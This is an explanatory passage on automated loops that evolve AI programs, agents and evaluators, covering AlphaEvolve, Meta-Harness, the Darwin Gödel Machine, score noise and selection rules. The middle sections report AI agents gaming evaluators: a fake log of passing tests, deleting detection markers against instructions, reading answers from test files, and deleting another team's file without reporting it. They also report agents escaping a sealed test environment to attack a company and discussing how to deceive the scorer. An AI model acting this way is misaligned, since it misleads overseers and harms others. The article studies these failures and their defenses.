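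Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve's design by removing one component at a time. On a matrix-multiplication problem, results got worse when every proposal started from the initial program, when the prompt had no background material, when only a small model wrote the changes, when AlphaEvolve could edit only one function, and when the instructions did not evolve.

### What AlphaEvolve found

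The best-known result concerns the multiplication of matrices, which are square or rectangular tables of numbers. The textbook method for two 4×4 matrices uses 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method reduces this to 49, and AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the numbers may be complex. Mathematicians already knew of methods with fewer than 49, but those work only at this size. The new one also works when each entry is itself a matrix, so it can be applied repeatedly to multiply matrices of any size. If a method of this type uses $R$ multiplications for the 4×4 case, the work for an $n \times n$ matrix grows in proportion to:

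$$n^{\log_4 R}$$

The exponent falls from about 2.807 for $R=49$ to 2.792 for $R=48$. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 matrix sizes in total.

Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. For example, it found an arrangement of 593 non-overlapping spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size, beating the previous record of 592.

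Several other results went into use at Google. AlphaEvolve used a simulation based on past workloads to write a short formula for assigning computing jobs to machines. After the formula performed well on more recent workloads, Google deployed it across its data centers, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. Another program made a calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster on average, which shortened the training run by 1%. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary parts from a chip circuit, although Google's later design tools found the same simplification independently.

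Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner then applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and reported the failures along with the successes. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, beat it in several and fell short in others. For most of the problems, they evolved programs that search for a good mathematical object instead of building one directly. Each program started from the best object so far and had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve it, so one slow call to a language model could lead to millions of fast trials. Early programs tended to make large changes, and later ones made fine adjustments.

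On other problems, AlphaEvolve searched for one program that works at every size of the problem. This was harder but gave more insight. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved that it works, and a third AI system turned the proof into a form that a computer can check.

Georgiev and colleagues report that an expert's hint almost always improved AlphaEvolve's results, and that the system did much better for users who knew the subject. In one problem, the aim was to leave out as many as possible of the $q^2$ points in a grid while keeping a certain property. AlphaEvolve at first left out only about $q \log q$ points. When the researchers told it that about $q^{3/2}$ was possible, without explaining how, it quickly found constructions that came close to this number and later matched it.

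The best choice of model depended on the problem. On a fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one whose output cost roughly 30 times as much, so it could beat the previous record for a few dollars. On the grid problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Some runs that used only the strongest models did worse than runs that occasionally used a weaker one, possibly because the weaker model added variety.

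Setting up one of these problems took a few hours on average, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, spent months working out which constraints and scores would lead the system to valid solutions. Mathematical problems often come with a precise measure of success, while in other fields the user may have to find one by seeing what goes wrong.

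Other groups can now build systems like AlphaEvolve. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is best at finding the right combination of standard ideas and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new ideas. Other kinds of AI system have since made progress on such problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists ten results from an internal OpenAI model, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture.

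### Whole scaffolds

A proposer that can edit the whole scaffold can add tools, change how the agent uses its memory, or split a task among several model calls. But testing each candidate takes a lot of compute, and a mistake anywhere in the code can make the agent fail every task.

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) introduced this approach in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS). In their system, Meta Agent Search, a fixed proposer based on GPT-4 writes agents that run on the cheaper GPT-3.5. The system provides basic operations such as calling the model, so the proposer writes just one function that takes a task and returns an answer. The proposer reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes a new idea, turns it into code and checks twice that the idea is new. If the code fails during testing, the proposer can try to repair it up to five times. The finished agent then joins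 the archive with its score, even if the score is low.

Keeping weak agents proved useful on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few colored grids. The best agent used a complex feedback system to improve its answers. Parts of that system first appeared in the 5th, 11th and 12th agents, which did not score especially well.

Editing an agent's code also gained more than editing only its prompt on mathematics and reading comprehension. On a mathematics benchmark, the best hand-designed agent, in which several copies of the model debate the answer, scored 39.0%. An agent with an automatically optimized prompt scored 30.6%, and Meta Agent Search reached 53.4%. A change to the code can turn a single model call into a debate, which rewording the prompt cannot do. On reading comprehension, the best hand-designed agent scored 65.8, prompt optimization 69.1 and Meta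 Agent Search 79.4. Differences on science and general-knowledge questions were within the margin of error. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of code somewhat, because OPRO, the prompt optimizer, was an early method that used only past prompts and their scores. Some of the new agents also generated and combined several answers, a form of test-time scaling.

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair et al., 2026) gives the proposer far more information and fewer rules. The proposer is Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each earlier candidate has a folder containing its source code, scores and execution traces, which record the prompts, tool calls and replies from each run. The proposer searches these files with ordinary commands, decides what went wrong and writes new scaffolds, each as a single Python file. It follows no fixed rule in choosing which candidate to build on. A quick check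 rejects files that do not fit the required format before full testing. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

On Terminal-Bench 2, the proposer's first two candidates both did worse than the original. Each combined a repair to the code with the same change to the prompt. The proposer identified this shared change as the likely cause and tested the code repairs separately. It later switched to adding something new without altering the existing parts, and this produced the best scaffold of the run. *MoMHa* (2026), which extends Meta-Harness to optimize safety and token use as well as accuracy, limits its proposer to one structural change at a time, chosen from a fixed list.

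Lee and colleagues first tested Meta-Harness on three text-classification tasks. The selected scaffold scored 48.6% on the test questions, compared with 40.9% for ACE, and added less than a quarter as much text to the model's input. On nine datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1%, against 70.2% for ACE. In mathematics, the loop wrote a scaffold that looks up similar solved problems. Across five models, four of which were not used in the search, this raised the average score from 34.1% to 38.8%, though a standard keyword search already reached 37.5%. With Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2, the new scaffold scored 76.4%, against 74.7% for the better of the two scaffolds it started from. This is weaker evidence, because the search and the final measurement used the same 89 tasks.

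### Does more freedom give better results?

Results from different papers are a poor guide to how much a loop should edit. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) concludes that papers cannot yet be compared fairly because they use different models, budgets, tools and ways of reporting cost. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2026) compare loops more directly in *Harnessing Agentic Evolution*. They ran several loops for 20 rounds each on Terminal-Bench and on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of ARC, with Gemini 3 Flash as the fixed model, and averaged the scores over three runs.

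| Method | What the loop edits | Terminal-Bench | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Nothing | 28.6 | 21.8 |
| GEPA | Prompts | 41.4 | 22.5 |
| SPO | Prompts | 42.9 | 25.0 |
| AFlow | The workflow | 44.3 | 31.8 |
| Meta Agent Search | The agent's code | 38.6 | 36.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code, including the part that makes changes | 44.3 | 29.8 |
| AEvo | The agent's code and the search procedure | 53.8 | 47.0 |

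On ARC-AGI-2, all the loops that could change the workflow or code beat those that edited only prompts, but on Terminal-Bench, the two prompt methods beat Meta Agent Search. Editing the prompt is therefore a sensible place to start when better instructions could plausibly fix the failures. Letting the loop change the workflow or code makes more sense when the agent lacks a tool or needs a different sequence of steps.

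AEvo, built by Zhang and colleagues, edits the search itself. Its "meta-agent" is a coding agent that reads the record so far and changes the procedure for making candidates, such as how it picks a parent or summarizes failures. The new procedure then runs for several rounds before the meta-agent intervenes again. In one run on ARC-AGI-2, the meta-agent found and fixed a bug in reading the agent's observations that had made the feedback useless. AEvo cost about three times as much as the other loops, so its lead over them does not show that editing the search is the best use of a given budget.

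### What the proposer sees

In the earlier example of 50 broken projects, the original scaffold's score of 0.40 shows that 30 repairs failed, but not why. Error messages might show that the test command was missing in ten projects. Full traces might show that in another ten, the agent kept rereading the same long file until it ran out of steps.

Loops differ widely in how much of this information they pass on. Lee and colleagues estimate that one evaluation produces about 2,000 tokens of feedback in OPRO, 8,000 in GEPA and 22,000 in AlphaEvolve, but up to 10 million in Meta-Harness. The stored files are usually far too large for the Meta-Harness proposer to read at once, so it chooses which to open. In the most demanding experiment, it opened a median of 82 files per round.

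Lee and colleagues also tested how much the traces contribute by running Meta-Harness on text classification with three levels of information. The proposer could read the code of earlier candidates at every level.

| Information in addition to code | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

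With full traces, even the median candidate beat the best one from either of the other versions. The summaries written by a language model hardly helped, perhaps because they left out the details that explained the failures. The difference is large, but it comes from a single type of task and one strong proposer, and accuracy was measured on the search set. A weaker model might struggle to find the relevant details in so many files.

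The evaluator can also use error messages to find other useful information for the proposer. When Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to write code for a specialized AMD chip, the evaluator looked up the sections of the technical manual that matched each compiler error and added them to the feedback. Code from GPT-4o used an average of 4.3% of the chip's vector-processing capacity after up to ten rounds of correction, 16.3% when the agent could also search technical manuals, and 30.5% with GEPA. Access to the manuals without GEPA therefore produced a little under half of the total gain.

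Earlier candidates are useful too, as the AlphaEvolve test without evolution showed, but the proposer does not need to see all of them. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) treats the choice of which archived agents to show as a separate step in the loop. Showing the proposer less information sometimes works better. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a construction that works at every size, they got more general ideas by showing AlphaEvolve its best solutions for small sizes only. In the AEvo run on ARC-AGI-2, the search got stuck, then improved after the meta-agent dropped old feedback and asked for more varied candidates.

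The proposer should not have access to the evaluator's inner workings or the file that holds the official scores. AEvo keeps both out of reach, so its agents can only submit candidates and read the results. Zhang and colleagues removed this protection, along with the system's organized record of past candidates, in three runs of a task to speed up a program. One run still found a solution nearly as fast as the best from the full system. In the other two, the agents found ways to cheat the evaluator and never produced a valid result.

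## Scoring candidates: noise, cost and score gaming

A loop builds on the candidates with the best scores, so it may keep a candidate that scored well through random error or by exploiting a systematic weakness in the evaluator. A slow or expensive evaluator also limits how many candidates the loop can test.

### Kinds of evaluator

The common kinds of evaluator differ in speed, noise and how easily a candidate can game them by raising its score without doing the intended task better.

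| Evaluator | Typical speed | Noise | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Seconds to minutes | None | Very hard, if the formal statement matches the intended theorem |
| Unit tests | Seconds to minutes | Low | Moderate, since a program can recognize the test inputs |
| Simulator | Seconds to hours | Depends on how much the simulation varies by chance | Moderate, since a candidate can exploit errors in the simulation |
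| Benchmark average | Hours | High, since the agent's attempts vary | Depends on the check behind each task |
| Model as judge | Seconds to minutes | Moderate | Easy, since convincing text can hide bad work |

The most reliable evaluators cover the fewest tasks. Lean can check every step of a formal proof, but no program can check whether a research paper deserves publication, so a loop that improves paper-writing agents usually uses a model as the judge. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) evolved such a judge against papers with known decisions. The judge agreed with 88% of the decisions on new papers, but it accepted papers by AI agents 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as papers by people.

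Model judges also have trouble with work that is almost right. Iacob and colleagues gave evolved code reviewers a mix of correct and faulty repairs. The faulty ones passed 91% of the official tests on average, and only the best reviewer rejected most of these repairs.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a loop tries 50 scaffolds that are all equally good, and each has a 50% chance of solving any question. Each scaffold attempts 100 questions. If $s$ is the true score and $n$ the number of questions, the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true value, is:

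$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

About two-thirds of the scores will therefore fall within 5 points of 50%. But the loop picks the highest score, not a typical one. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the probability that a single score ends up less than $z$ standard errors above the true value. All $m$ scores do so with probability $\Phi(z)^m$, so the middle of the range for the highest score is where:

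$$\Phi(z)^m = \frac{1}{2}$$

For $m = 50$, this gives $\Phi(z) = 0.986$ and, under the usual bell curve, $z = 2.2$. The winner will typically score $50 + 2.2 \times 5 = 61\%$, although none of the scaffolds is better than the others. The same calculation gives the winner's typical score for other sizes of search:

| Candidates, all truly at 50% | 100 questions | 400 questions | 2,500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
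| 10 | 57.5% | 53.7% | 51.5% |
| 50 | 61.0% | 55.5% | 52.2% |
| 500 | 65.0% | 57.5% | 53.0% |

The false gain grows slowly with the number of candidates and halves when the number of questions quadruples. It is also smaller when agents solve some questions nearly every time and others almost never. If each scaffold has a 90% chance of solving each question in one half of the set and a 10% chance of solving each of the rest, the standard error is 3 points and the winner typically scores about 57%.

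Real candidates do differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. If their true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the expected genuine share of the lead over the average candidate is:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

With $\tau = 2$ points and $\sigma = 5$ points, 14% of the lead is genuine. The best of 50 candidates would score about 62%, but its true score would be just under 52%. With $\tau = 5$ points, half of the lead is genuine, and a winner that scores 66% has a true score of about 58%. Selection therefore still works with noisy scores, but the true gain is smaller than the measured gain.

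Testing the winner again on new tasks reveals that the gain was false. On 100 new questions, the 61% scaffold has an expected score of 50% and less than a 2% chance of reaching 61% again. The original scaffold should attempt the same questions, in case they are easier or harder than the old ones. This test is also noisy, because the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 7 points. If researchers retest the ten best candidates and report the highest new score, they select on luck again.

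*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a drop of this kind in a loop where coding agents rewrite their own code. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the initial agent scored 14.0% and the best later agent 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the initial agent scored 14.2% and the best agent 30.7%. Most of the gain was real, but the search score overstated it.

A loop can also allow for noise while it is still searching. Iacob and colleagues rank candidates by a cautious estimate called the "best belief". For a candidate with $S$ successes and $F$ failures, this is the 5% point of a standard probability distribution for its true success rate:

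$$BB = \text{Quantile}_{0.05}\left[\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F)\right]$$

A candidate that solves 8 of 10 tasks gets a best belief of 0.53. One that solves 65 of 100 gets 0.57 and ranks higher, because 100 tasks give stronger evidence than 10.

### Staged evaluation

Scoring candidates usually costs much more than writing them. In the main searches that Iacob and colleagues analyzed, scoring candidates on validation tasks accounted for 65% to 70% of the cost of running the models, and writing new candidates accounted for at most 23%.

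Staged evaluation reduces the cost of scoring by giving every candidate a few tasks and only the promising ones more. On SWE-bench, Zhang and colleagues first gave each agent ten tasks to check that it could still edit code. Agents that passed this check went on to attempt 50 more. If an agent solved over 40% of the 60 tasks and ranked among the top two so far, it attempted another 140. The researchers set the 40% threshold after seeing how much scores varied in trial runs.

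The savings depend on how many candidates pass each stage. In the following example for 80 candidates, the numbers that pass are invented:

| Stage | Candidates | New tasks for each | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 8 | 140 | 1,120 |
| Total | | | 4,420 |

Giving all 80 candidates the full 200 tasks would take 16,000 attempts, so staging cuts the number by 72%.

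An early stage can discard a good candidate. On Polyglot, an agent had to solve more than 40% of its first ten tasks, or at least five, to attempt the larger set. An agent with a true success rate of 60% would miss this target 17% of the time, while one with a rate of 30% would reach it 15% of the time. Some good candidates may also score poorly at first for reasons other than luck. A scaffold that keeps careful notes may waste steps on short tasks and help only on long ones, so the first stage should include both. Zhang and colleagues limited the damage by keeping low-scoring agents in the archive as possible parents if they could still edit code.

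Using a cheaper model for the agents under test also saves money. In a search for better paper reviewers, Iacob and colleagues kept GPT-5.5 as the proposer but ran the candidates on Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from NVIDIA. The search cost about 13 times less, and its best reviewer was nearly as accurate when run on GPT-5.5 in the final test. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, Nic Lane, one of the researchers, calls this result narrow. It covers only one task, and a scaffold that suits a cheap model may not suit a stronger one.

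### How score gaming arises and how it shows

Score gaming doesn't require any intention to cheat. Suppose one candidate in a hundred happens to contain a trick that earns a perfect score. A run with 80 candidates then has a 55% chance of producing at least one such candidate, and the loop will keep it as the final result because nothing else scores as high.

In a scaffold loop, the agent may game its score by cheating on a single task during evaluation, or the proposer may write a scaffold that makes the agent cheat routinely.

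The clearest warning sign of score gaming is a score that keeps rising while results on an independent check do not. Noise can produce the same gap, but a candidate that was merely lucky will probably score lower when it repeats the same tasks with the same evaluator. A candidate that games the evaluator will score just as high on the rerun and drop only when a different evaluator checks its work.

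The candidate's code may also show the trick directly. A function for reading dates might contain lines like these:

```
if text == "03/04/2026": return "2026-04-03"
if text == "25/12/2026": return "2026-12-25"
return old_parse(text)
```

If the tests use only these two dates, the function passes all of them and still misreads every other date.

Another sign is reported work that is missing from the log. For example, an agent may report that all tests passed when the log contains no command to run them. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by Sakana AI, which helped build the system, describes an agent that wrote a fake log of successful tests. This log then became part of the model's input, so the agent continued as if its changes had passed.

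### The experiment on invented tool use

Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the input became very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text, without using the tool. They tried to remove this fault with the same loop of proposal, scoring and selection.

To detect this, the researchers had the scaffold add special markers to its record whenever an agent actually used a tool. If these markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it earned one point if it invented no tool use and another if it used tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average over the tasks, with a maximum of 2.

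The loop ran for 150 rounds. One agent scored 1.67 without gaming the metric, by keeping better records of tool use and deleting invented calls from the model's output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage, but it had removed the markers from the scaffold, against explicit instructions, so the model could go on inventing tool results without the detector finding them.

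Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents during self-modification, and report that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see it. Hiding the code did not fully prevent gaming, because the detector relied on markers produced by a part of the scaffold that the agents could edit. A rule that returned the highest-scoring agent would have chosen the one that cheated.

### How often current models cheat

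Cheating rates vary widely between current models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

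Small differences in this ranking mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the error range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's definition covers more than fooling a test. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

Cheating can greatly inflate a benchmark score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. Under normal instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some searched the internet for published solutions, while others read the answer from the test system's files. A loop that selected candidates by pass rate would have rewarded both kinds of cheating.

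Past cheating can also encourage more cheating, which matters when a proposer reads an archive of earlier candidates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied teams of agents that shared a record of their submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated. When Vaid changed only the label on the cheat from accepted to rejected, most agents still copied it. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

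Vaid studied teams rather than evolutionary loops, but the teams' shared record worked much like an archive. If a loop gives a gamed candidate a score of zero but leaves its code visible, later proposers may therefore learn the trick from it. Developers can keep such candidates for their own review and hide them from the proposer.

### Defenses against gaming

**Hidden tests** catch programs that special-case the visible ones. If the proposer sees 20 dates and the evaluator checks another 200, memorizing the first 20 does little to raise the score. But the score reveals something about the hidden tests, and a loop can adapt to them over hundreds of rounds. Iacob and colleagues therefore hide the validation results from the proposer and keep a held-out set for the end.

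**An evaluator that the agent cannot edit** prevents direct tampering. It should run outside the agent's working environment and produce all of its own evidence, since the markers in the tool-use experiment failed because the agent controlled them. The agent must also be unable to break out of its environment. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped their sealed test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages, partly about ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

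**Human review of changes** can catch tricks that the evaluator misses. Sakana AI says it found the missing markers quickly because it had a record of every change in each lineage. Reading everything is impractical in a long run, but reviewers can concentrate on sudden jumps in the score and on the final winner. Models can help. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a model to read each agent's full record and flag cheating, but treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, used a similar tool and had people confirm every successful cheat it reported.

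Telling agents not to cheat helps less. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. These instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the models cheated more. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches toward probing the test system, which may be harder to notice.

### When a fixed evaluator stops being useful

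Even an honest, accurate evaluator can stop being useful as the candidates improve. Once nearly all pass, the remaining differences in their scores are mostly noise, so selection is close to random. In the University of Cambridge article, Alex Iacob describes the test as a ceiling that the agent cannot climb past.

Iacob and colleagues produced this situation deliberately by running a paper-writing loop with a reviewer that never changed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the papers that the best agent wrote for validation. But the reviewer was right about only 78% of papers with known decisions, so its approval didn't show that the 75 papers were good. The loop could no longer improve the agent because all of its papers were already getting the best possible result.

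For coding, researchers can respond by adding harder tasks. When a model is the judge, they need a stricter or more accurate one, but if the judge changes during a search, the old and new scores are not comparable. A loop that can select its own judge may also select a lenient one.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The Red Queen Gödel Machine deals with both problems by improving evaluators alongside agents under strict rules. Each candidate is a folder of code containing agents for the task, an evaluator and a proposer. The proposer can edit all the code, including its own, except the program that runs the search and records the scores.

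The search consists of periods called epochs:

1. At the start of an epoch, the system freezes one evaluator, which grades every agent until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile, the loop writes new evaluators and scores them on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples whose correct grades come from people or tests. The proposer never sees these results.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator replaces the frozen one only if its best belief on the anchor is higher. A tie keeps the old one.
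4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents and their work, along with scores from other sources, such as unit tests.

The anchor makes it hard for the loop to drift towards a lenient judge. Let $Q$ be an evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor. If every estimate of $Q$ is within $\eta$ of the true value, and the evaluator with the highest estimate wins, then:

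$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta$$

In the worst case, the new evaluator's estimate is too high by $\eta$ and the old one's is too low by $\eta$. If estimates are accurate to within 3 points, a replacement could therefore lower accuracy by at most 6 points.

Replacing erased scores costs money, so the system regrades old work only when the search returns to it. Epochs also double in length to limit regrading, with checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. Even if the system regraded everything so far at each checkpoint, a search with $B$ evaluations would need fewer than $2B$ regrades in total.

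An optional step makes evaluators stricter. When a new evaluator takes over, the papers that the old one accepted form an "adversarial pool", and later evaluators earn credit for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that accepted about 30% of both AI-written and human-written papers. It was 80% accurate on human-written papers, compared with 88% for the more lenient reviewer from the ordinary loop. Rewarding rejection also assumes that the accepted AI papers were mostly bad, which nobody checked.

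### Results of the Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob and colleagues compared the system with HGM-H, a similar search whose evaluators never change. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, both searches used GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting for the coding agents. They used GPT-5.5 on the other tasks.

| Task | Final measurement | HGM-H | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
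| Coding, DeepSWE | Pass rate on 28 tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Coding, Polyglot | Pass rate on 166 tasks | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Paper writing | Acceptance by four model reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Proof writing | Average grade out of 7 from three model graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding results are weak evidence of an advantage. The scores are 23 tasks against 21 on DeepSWE and about 119 against 116 on Polyglot. Both coding loops already had reliable tests, and the evolving evaluator was an additional code reviewer. Its grades may have helped the search, but 83% of the accepted code changes on DeepSWE edited code that the coder and the reviewer shared, so some of the gain may have come from work on the reviewer that happened to improve the coder too.

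The paper-writing gain is much larger. The search that produced the 40.5% cost about five times as much as HGM-H's, but an agent found at a cost similar to HGM-H's still reached 38.8%. A reviewer from an earlier system, which had no part in either search, accepted 43% of this agent's papers and 12% of HGM-H's. No human reviewed the papers, so the results show only that the agents learned to satisfy a range of model reviewers, which may differ from doing better research.

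In proof writing, the score of 4.33 includes grades from an evaluator that evolved together with the winning agent. Without that evaluator's grades, the agent averages 4.03, against 3.60 for HGM-H and 4.08 for Huang and Yang's hand-built system of checking and revision. It also took about four times as much search as HGM-H, and the two scored the same when the amounts of search were closer. With only 20 problems, none of these differences is conclusive.

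Harder tasks can serve the same purpose as a stricter judge. Iacob and colleagues had agents write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk, then tested whether the agents could write ones that taught it to jump. All five runs produced a jumping robot when the search included obstacles, compared with three of five when it didn't.

The method depends above all on the anchor. People had already graded the papers and proofs, and the code reviewers learned from repairs with known outcomes. A field without such examples would have nothing to check the evaluators against. The anchor must also resemble what the agents now produce, because a reviewer that is accurate on human papers may still misjudge AI-written ones. The adversarial pool was useful for this reason. Since the loop picks the best of many evaluators on the same anchor, the winner's score is biased upward,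 as it was with the 50 equal scaffolds. The final accuracy must therefore be measured on examples that weren't used to choose the evaluator.

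## Selecting candidates: keep-the-best rules, archives and tournaments

A selection rule determines whether the loop keeps a candidate after scoring it and which candidate it changes next. The simplest rule keeps a new version only if it scores higher than the current one. Other rules store many candidates, or compare them in pairs when the evaluator is a judge that cannot give reliable scores.

### Keeping only the best version

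The simplest rule is hill climbing, which stores a single candidate and has no settings to tune. It works well when each useful change raises the score by itself.

Hill climbing gets stuck when the first step towards a better version lowers the score. In a scaffold loop, for example, adding a note-taking tool might cut the number of repaired projects from 20 to 18, until a second change limits the tool's use and raises the number to 27. Hill climbing discards the tool after the first test, so it can reach 27 only if the proposer happens to include both changes in one candidate.

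In Zhang and colleagues' run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, two agents in the lineage of the best agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Hill climbing would have discarded these agents and lost their descendants, including the best agent. Noise may have caused one or both of the dips, but hill climbing would have discarded the agents either way.

Noise also leads hill climbing to accept changes that do harm. Suppose the current version and a new one each attempt 100 questions and solve about half of them. Each score has a standard error $\sigma$ of 5 points, and the difference between the two has a standard error of about 7. A loop can protect itself by requiring the new version to win by at least a margin $\delta$. If the true improvement is $g$, the chance of acceptance is roughly:

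$$P(\text{accept}) = \Phi\left(\frac{g-\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

| True change | Accepted without a margin | Accepted with a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points worse | 34% | 3% |
| No change | 50% | 8% |
| 5 points better | 76% | 24% |
| 10 points better | 92% | 50% |

The margin blocks nearly all harmful changes, but it also rejects three-quarters of the candidates that are truly 5 points better. Using more questions eases this trade-off. With 400 questions, a 5-point margin accepts half of the 5-point improvements and still only 8% of the changes that have no effect.

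A margin does not help if the current version was kept because of a lucky score. Suppose a scaffold with a true score of 50% once scored 61%. A new scaffold with a true score of 55% has only a 12% chance of scoring higher than that, so the loop may reject real improvements for many rounds. Retesting the current version alongside each promising challenger removes this problem but takes more attempts.

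### Islands and grids

A loop is less likely to get stuck if it keeps a population of varied candidates. One way to keep them varied is to divide the population into islands, groups that evolve separately and only occasionally exchange candidates. An early success on one island then cannot displace ideas on the others that take longer to improve. FunSearch periodically emptied the half of its islands with the weakest best programs and restarted each from a good program on a surviving island. Using more islands leaves fewer candidates to develop the ideas on each one. If a loop can try 100 candidates and divides them evenly among five islands, each island gets only 20.

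Another method, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into a grid by their type and keeps the best one in each cell. The developer chooses the features that define the cells. For coding agents, the features might be the kind of change and the number of model calls per task:

| | Up to 10 calls | More than 10 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only the prompt | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Adds a tool | 0.40 | 0.52 |

A new scaffold that adds a tool, makes eight calls and scores 0.43 replaces the scaffold in its cell that scored 0.40, even though two other cells hold better scaffolds of a different type and the best overall scores 0.52. The loop keeps it because it is the best scaffold that has a tool and makes few calls, and its tool may later be useful elsewhere. Grids suit loops that test thousands of candidates, such as AlphaEvolve, whose program database combines ideas from grids and islands. They suit scaffold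 loops less well, because three features with ten levels each give 1,000 cells, and a loop that tests 80 scaffolds would leave most cells empty.

### Archives and the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula

An archive can simply keep every usable candidate and leave the choice to the moment when the loop needs a parent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, any archived agent without a perfect score can become a parent. Zhang and colleagues make the choice at random, with probabilities that depend on an agent's score $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, and on its number of children $n_i$:

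$$s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{1+n_i}, \qquad p_i = \frac{s_i h_i}{s_1h_1+s_2h_2+\dots+s_Nh_N}$$

The term $s_i$ rises with the score, most steeply around 0.5. The term $h_i$ falls with each child, which moves the search towards agents that it has explored less. Here are the probabilities for an invented archive of three agents:

| Agent | Score | Children | $s_i$ | $h_i$ | $s_i h_i$ | Probability |
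|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 11% |

Agent A has the highest score, but it already has four children, so agent B is the most likely to be selected as a parent. Before A had any children, its probability of being selected was 61%. Even the weak agent C is selected in about one of every nine draws.

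Only children that can still edit code count towards $n_i$, so an agent whose changes always break the software never loses selection weight. The formula's constants suit agents that solve around half of the tasks. $s_i$ rises by a factor of about 2.5 between scores of 0.2 and 0.3, but by only 3% between 0.8 and 0.9, so in an archive of strong agents the score would hardly affect selection.

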